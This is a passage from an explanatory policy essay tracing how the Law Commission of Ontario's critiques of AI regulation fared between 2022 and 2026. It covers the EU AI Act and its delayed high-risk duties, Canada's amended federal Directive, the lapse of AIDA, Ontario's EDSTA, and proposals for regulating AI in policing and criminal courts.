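The report also said that the European proposal would "necessarily influence" lawmakers around the world, whether towards its approach or away from it. That prediction is not very informative, because almost any later law would satisfy it. The report's doubt about Canada is more useful because events could prove it wrong.

The report's conclusion concerns only what Canadian legislatures would do. Canadian companies that sold into Europe would have to follow the European rules in any case. They might want Canada to adopt the same rules so that they had only one set to follow, or they might see no need for Canadian rules at all.

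The LCO and the chair still wanted Canada to legislate. They argued that clear legal duties would give people reason to trust AI, which would protect the heavy investments that governments and companies had made in Canadian AI.

### From findings to recommendations

The Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) published its next report, *Accountable AI*, on 16 June 2022. The report made 19 recommendations, most of them for the provincial government. Ontario had published draft principles for the ethical use of AI that January. The LCO commended the principles but wanted more work on their legal status, scope and enforceability.

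Several of the LCO's recommendations address gaps that the comparison found. The LCO recommended that Ontario put its AI framework into legislation and regulations, and that it not deploy high-risk systems until the framework was in place. The framework should also apply to municipalities, provincial agencies, courts and tribunals. Impact assessments should identify prohibited and high-risk systems. The LCO also wanted minimum requirements for every public-sector system regardless of risk, which the European proposal did not have, and an explicit requirement to comply with the Charter and human rights law, which the Directive lacked.

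The report also recommended a provincial version of the Directive. It had criticized the federal one for not being legislation, and it wanted the provincial directive in addition to a statute, to guide agencies on procedural fairness. The LCO listed questions the new directive should cover, such as what counts as notice and what kind of reasons a system must give, but mostly left the answers to the government.

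The LCO made one recommendation specifically for criminal justice, a separate framework for systems such as facial recognition, predictive policing and bail risk assessments. *Accountable AI* was about civil and administrative justice, so the LCO did not detail what that framework should contain, even though it had called the gap urgent seven months earlier.

The LCO also considered an individual right to challenge AI decisions, but decided against it for the time being. Kaminski and Urban (2021) had proposed this right in *The Right to Contest AI*, modelling it on due process, the American counterpart of procedural fairness. They noted that proposals in the United States concentrated on regulating systems in advance, and they wanted the right added to such rules.

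The LCO replied that too many legal, technical and operational questions remained open, and that regulation and reforms to human rights and administrative law were more important for Ontario. It recommended studying the idea further. In discussing AI litigation, it also raised the concern that only people with plenty of money and expert lawyers might be able to challenge a complex system.

This order of priorities is defensible, because nobody can contest a system without knowing that the government used it. But the LCO also wrote that regulation would not provide meaningful accountability unless people could realistically challenge decisions. It called for "access to meaningful remedies" and said that the province should not use its Crown liability statute to block negligence claims over AI. It did not explain how an applicant without a lawyer would bring such a claim or prove that the software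 was at fault.

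## How Europe and Canada changed their rules from 2022 to 2026

The European Union adopted the AI Act in 2024, correcting several weaknesses that the LCO and the chair had found in the draft. In 2026 it postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Canada widened the Directive, but its only general AI bill died in January 2025. Ontario passed a short statute on AI in its public sector that leaves most details to regulations.

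### What the AI Act did about the eight weaknesses

The LCO's first objection was that fundamental rights had little place in the draft. Article 1 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) makes protecting them one of the law's purposes, alongside improving the internal market. Smuha explains in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* that public authorities must also assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they use it, and so must companies that use such a system to judge creditworthiness or set insurance prices. The Act calls these organisations "deployers" instead of "users", the draft's term.

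Article 26 of the Act also requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system from Annex III makes or helps make a decision about them. Article 86 lets them ask for an explanation if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. Under the 2021 draft, a visa applicant whose file went through sorting software would have received neither the notice nor an explanation.

The four bans became eight. The ban on social scoring now covers companies as well as public authorities, where the scoring leads to bad treatment that is unjustified or in an unrelated setting. The new bans cover emotion recognition at work and in schools, databases built by scraping faces from the internet or CCTV, and software that infers traits such as religion from biometric data. Police also may not use software to predict that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. Software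 may still support a human assessment based on verifiable facts, and the ban generally doesn't cover forecasts of which streets will have burglaries.

The EU kept all three exceptions for live facial recognition, including the one for finding suspects, but cut the list of offences from 32 to 16. It dropped fraud and corruption, the kind of crime the LCO had objected to. Police in Lyon can use the technology only if French law permits it and a court or independent authority approves, with a short grace period in emergencies. Searching recorded footage for a suspect now usually needs authorisation too.

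The Act widened the draft's high-risk category in some ways and narrowed it in others. The education heading now includes software that watches for cheating in exams, but still omits software that recommends pupils for discipline in general. The European Commission can add uses only within the existing eight areas. Article 6 also added an exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task. Providers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify, although a system that profiles people never can.

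The Act contains no liability rules for people harmed by a system. The EU dealt with part of this in a new product liability directive, which expressly covers software and is due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026. A separate proposal on AI liability would have made it easier to prove fault, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

The LCO already thought the national authorities and European board excessive, and the Act added an AI Office inside the European Commission, a scientific panel and an advisory forum. Supervision became more complicated partly because of a new chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. The Council and the Parliament added this chapter during the negotiations, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated briefing, *AI Act* (2025). Providers of these models must document them, and those whose models pose "systemic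 risk" must also test for dangers and report serious incidents. The LCO had expected the EU to cover newer dangers only after something had gone wrong, but legislators acted sooner on general-purpose models.

The maximum fine for a prohibited practice rose to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to *Chapter II*, a page on an independent website about the Act. Most other fines fell. The maximum for breaking the requirements for high-risk systems is now €15 million or 3% of turnover. In the draft, it was 6% for breaches of the data rules and 4% for breaches of the other requirements. A company with a turnover of €10 billion that trained a hiring system on badly unrepresentative data would therefore face a maximum fine of €300 million, half the maximum under the draft.

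### Why the high-risk rules are late

The LCO's last objection was the wait of 24 months before the rules applied. For high-risk systems, the wait has become much longer.

Companies need technical standards to know what "accurate" or "representative" means for a particular product, and a system that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the law. The European Commission asked the standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. The bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August. According to the European Parliament's briefing, only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

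On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), which would postpone the high-risk duties. An omnibus is a law that amends several others at once. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, the Parliament endorsed it on 16 June and the Council adopted it on 29 June, according to *EU AI Act*, a client alert from the law firm Shumaker. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July, less than a week before most of the original high-risk duties would have started.

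| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| **2 February 2025** | The first eight bans |
| **2 August 2025** | Rules for general-purpose models; the governance structure; most penalties |
| **2 August 2026** | Most remaining rules, except those for high-risk systems |
| **2 December 2026** | New bans on AI-made intimate images and child abuse material |
| **2 December 2027** | Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring, visas and policing |
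| **2 August 2028** | Duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists the December 2026 addition as one ban, the ninth, covering both "nudification" apps and child sexual abuse material. The amending law adds them to Article 5 as two separate points, so some lists have ten bans.

As of December 2026, the ban on live facial recognition applies to French police forces, but the providers of their other high-risk software do not yet have to meet the AI Act's requirements on data, accuracy and human oversight. Those requirements will apply 40 months after the Act entered into force. Canadian government departments have had to assess their new systems since April 2020.

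### What changed in the Directive

The Treasury Board amended the Directive in April 2023, after its third review, and again in June 2025, after the fourth.

The 2023 amendments addressed one of Teresa Scassa's main criticisms by extending the Directive to systems that departments use on their own staff. A department must now assess software before using it to screen job applicants or rank employees for promotion. The amendments also clarified that the Directive covers software that only produces an assessment to help an official make a decision. The Directive still does not cover software that chooses where to advertise a benefit.

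Other changes require departments to test the model, as well as the data, for bias and to consider how a system affects people of different genders and backgrounds. They must also publish the peer review, or a plain-language summary of it, before the system goes into use, which makes a weak review easier to spot. The 2021 text had allowed departments to keep the review private.

The Treasury Board also changed its planned reviews of the Directive from every six months to every two years. That is still more often than most legislation is reviewed, but the promise of frequent revision had been one of the better arguments for using a directive.

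The LCO's larger criticisms still applied after both reviews. In October 2025 the federal government held a 30-day "national sprint" consultation on a new AI strategy. The LCO's submission, *National Sprint on Canada's AI Strategy* (2025), calls the Directive and its questionnaire "a good start but not a complete solution". The Directive was still not legislation, it covered less than administrative law does, and it gave people no right to contest decisions made by software.

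### The rise and fall of AIDA

The federal government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as the third part of Bill C-27, which also included privacy reform. AIDA was the closest Canada came to a general AI law.

AIDA placed its main duties on people responsible for "high-impact" systems, who would have had to identify, assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased output. The bill left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations, so it was hard for companies to know whether the law would apply to them and for Parliament to know what it was voting on.

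In November 2023 the minister responsible promised amendments that would name seven classes of high-impact system:

1. decisions about employment, from hiring to dismissal;
2. decisions about whether to provide someone with a service, at what price and how soon;
3. biometric systems that identify people or assess their behaviour or state of mind;
4. moderating and ranking content on online platforms;
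5. health care and emergency services;
6. decisions by courts and administrative bodies about the people before them;
7. tools that help police officers exercise their powers.

The list, which included police and courts, resembled Annex III in several places and addressed the LCO's complaint that Canada never identified dangerous uses in advance. But a high-impact system would have remained legal if the people responsible for it met their duties, so the list contained no outright bans like Europe's.

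AIDA would also have had little effect on government. Section 3 excluded federal institutions, and the LCO concluded that the Act would have reached public sector systems only indirectly. Even with the police class, if the RCMP had bought facial recognition software, the company selling it might have had to assess its risks, but the RCMP would have had no duties under the Act.

A House of Commons committee was still working on Bill C-27 when Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025. Prorogation ends a session and cancels government bills that have not passed, so AIDA lapsed after two and a half years. The seven classes, which had never become part of the bill, lapsed with it.

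### The case for Canada's narrower approach

The federal government did not revive AIDA. It published a new AI strategy in June 2026 and turned to legislation on particular subjects, with Bill C-34 covering online safety and chatbots and a separate bill covering privacy. The consultation on the strategy had set four goals: to speed up the safe adoption of AI, help Canadian AI companies grow, strengthen domestic computing infrastructure, and build public trust, skills and safety. The government's stated vision was AI that "serves the public good and inspires trust".

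There is a good case for this approach. The Treasury Board amended the Directive in 2023, while Parliament was still considering AIDA, and again in 2025, while Europe was still waiting for its technical standards. Throughout, officials had to give reasons for refusals and publish assessments. A narrow bill also avoids the problem AIDA had, because legislators can debate what a chatbot may do to a child without first defining every high-impact use of AI. The EU similarly responded to a specific, well-understood harm when it banned nudification apps in 2026.

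But changing rules quickly helps only if the rules cover the systems that cause problems. A law on chatbots does not cover a police force that buys facial recognition, and the Treasury Board cannot instruct a municipal force, however quickly it amends the Directive.

The LCO's main reply, in its October 2025 submission, concerned enforcement. The LCO returned to Scassa's point that the Directive lacks the legal status that "would create actionable rights for individuals". It asked for a federal statute on public sector AI, with public registers, compulsory impact assessments, bias audits, independent oversight and ways to challenge both systems and individual decisions.

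As in 2021, the LCO wanted to leave the technical detail out of the statute, so the Treasury Board could keep amending the Directive under such a law. But this doesn't remove the political difficulty of passing one. Parliament had just failed, after two and a half years, to pass a bill that also left the detail for later.

The submission tried to persuade a government interested in growth by arguing that trust comes before adoption. It cited a 2025 survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne that found only 34% of Canadians trusted AI systems, one of the lowest figures among the countries studied. The survey is decent evidence of a problem, but it does not show that a law on government AI would solve it. People may distrust AI for reasons that no impact assessment will address.

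The LCO had also moved closer to a single standard for government and business. In 2021 it had insisted that the two needed different regulation. By 2025 it wanted the federal public sector law to be the model for private companies, with the same duties on risk, bias, impact assessment and auditing. Governments would have extra duties of openness and procedural fairness.

### Ontario's short statute

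Ontario passed the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024 (EDSTA) in November 2024 as part of Bill 194. The Act defines public sector entities to include provincial bodies, municipalities, children's aid societies and school boards, so on paper it closes a gap that the Treasury Board could not.

The Act's AI sections are very brief. Organisations named in the regulations must tell the public about their use of AI, adopt an accountability framework and manage the risks. The regulations determine what each duty involves and can also prohibit certain uses of AI. Ontario left the AI sections out when it brought the first parts of the Act into force in January 2025.

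In its *Submission To Government of Ontario Bill 194 Consultations* (2024), the Law Commission of Ontario criticized Bill 194's AI provisions for filling only three sections and a page and a half. The provisions mentioned privacy but not human rights, and they excluded AI in criminal justice and the courts. The province had promised "no AI in secret" and a process for challenging decisions, but the bill did not require a public register or guarantee any such process.

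The LCO made ten recommendations and drafted actual wording for most of the amendments. Among other things, it proposed:

- **A public register** listing every AI system that a public body uses, with more information about riskier ones.
- **Notice to individuals** when a system makes or assists a decision about them.
- **Impact assessments** covering privacy, human rights and procedural fairness.
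- **An AI Commissioner** who would answer to the legislature and review the Act within two years.
- **No exemption for older systems** if they were high-risk.

The notice would have told people about "their right to contest" the system's use. The draft wording implied that this right existed but did not set out how anyone would exercise it. In 2022, *Accountable AI* had considered an individual right to challenge AI decisions but recommended only further study.

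The legislature did not adopt the main proposals. In October 2025 the LCO found that EDSTA still had no provisions on human rights, public registers, risk categories or impact assessments, and did not deal with criminal justice. The LCO had helped produce one of the missing tools in November 2024, when it and the Ontario Human Rights Commission released a step-by-step human rights impact assessment for AI, which the LCO was revising in 2026. Public bodies and companies can use the assessment, but EDSTA does not require them to.

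### Police and courts

According to the LCO's October 2025 submission, the law on AI in criminal justice had barely changed since 2021. No law specifically prohibited or regulated the riskiest police systems, such as real-time mass surveillance or predictive policing. Most police forces could adopt facial recognition without telling the public, assessing its effect on rights or checking afterwards that it worked. The law had no explicit warrant requirements for high-risk AI and no dedicated rules for AI evidence, including deepfakes.

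Some police forces had made their own rules. The RCMP had a national program for assessing new technologies. Toronto's police had a policy that bars them from considering tools it classes as "extreme risk", including mass surveillance and predictive policing. On predictive policing, the policy is stricter than the AI Act, which bans only some kinds of crime prediction. But it applies only to Toronto's police, and other forces can set different rules.

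The LCO asked the federal government, which is responsible for criminal law, to include police and courts in its strategy. It also asked for public consultations on which uses of AI to prohibit or automatically treat as high-risk. It had made the same request of Ontario a year earlier. It is a little surprising that the LCO still did not propose a list of such uses, four years after it criticized Canada in 2021 for not having one. It said it would begin its own project on these "red lines" in early 2026.

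The submission is also confusing about what already existed. It says that the Directive and EDSTA include red lines and advance identification of risk, but elsewhere it criticizes EDSTA for having no risk categories. The first statement most likely refers to general provisions for grading or restricting systems, which are very different from a list of banned uses.

The LCO expected to finish its criminal justice report in spring 2026 but published it in October. It had heard from more than 1,400 people across Ontario, according to *Why Canada needs AI regulation in criminal justice* (2026), an article in the Canadian Bar Association's magazine, CBA National. Ryan Fritsch, who led the project, told the magazine, "There are self-governance models, but we need more comprehensive, coherent policies."

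By then AI had reached other parts of the justice system. Crown prosecutors were allowed to use approved prompts in Microsoft Copilot to draft legal memos, and courts were using AI to help with research, transcripts and judgment writing. The magazine also covered Britain, where local forces choose their own tools much as Canadian forces do. Police in England and Wales scanned more than 4.6 million faces with live facial recognition in 2024.

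The Law Commission of Ontario's *AI in Criminal Justice* (2026) makes 29 recommendations. The central one is provincial legislation, either as amendments to EDSTA or as a companion law. *Law Commission pitches laws, frameworks for AI use in criminal justice* (So, 2026) reports that the law would set mandatory risk categories and require systems to comply with the Charter, human rights law and criminal procedural fairness. It would start from a precautionary principle, which generally means taking care before harm is proven.

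The report also recommends a public register, compulsory impact assessments and a dedicated body to supervise AI in criminal justice. Until that body exists, Ontario's Inspector General of Policing and its Law Enforcement Complaints Agency would take on extra oversight, with a public report every year on how police use AI. This is a sensible interim step because both institutions already exist, and Europe's experience suggests that setting up new supervisory bodies takes time.

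Ontario cannot do everything on this list alone, because it administers its courts and regulates its police, but the federal Parliament makes criminal law, including the rules of evidence in criminal trials. The LCO therefore proposed a joint federal-provincial committee on AI evidence. If police in Ontario identified a suspect by facial recognition, rules on AI evidence might determine what the prosecution had to disclose about the software and how a judge should assess its reliability.

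Fritsch and Nye Thomas, who wrote the report, said in October 2026 that "no Canadian government has enacted laws or regulations governing the use of AI" by police or criminal courts. The LCO and the chair had called the gap urgent almost five years earlier.

The report proposes more help than its predecessors did for people who have to fight these systems in court. *Accountable AI* had raised the concern that only wealthy people with expert lawyers could challenge a complex system. The new report recommends that the province give Legal Aid Ontario more money for cases involving AI evidence, and that Legal Aid set up a centre to train defence lawyers, research the technology and support test cases. A defendant could then get help from someone who knew what to ask about the software, even if the legislature had not passed any of the other rules.
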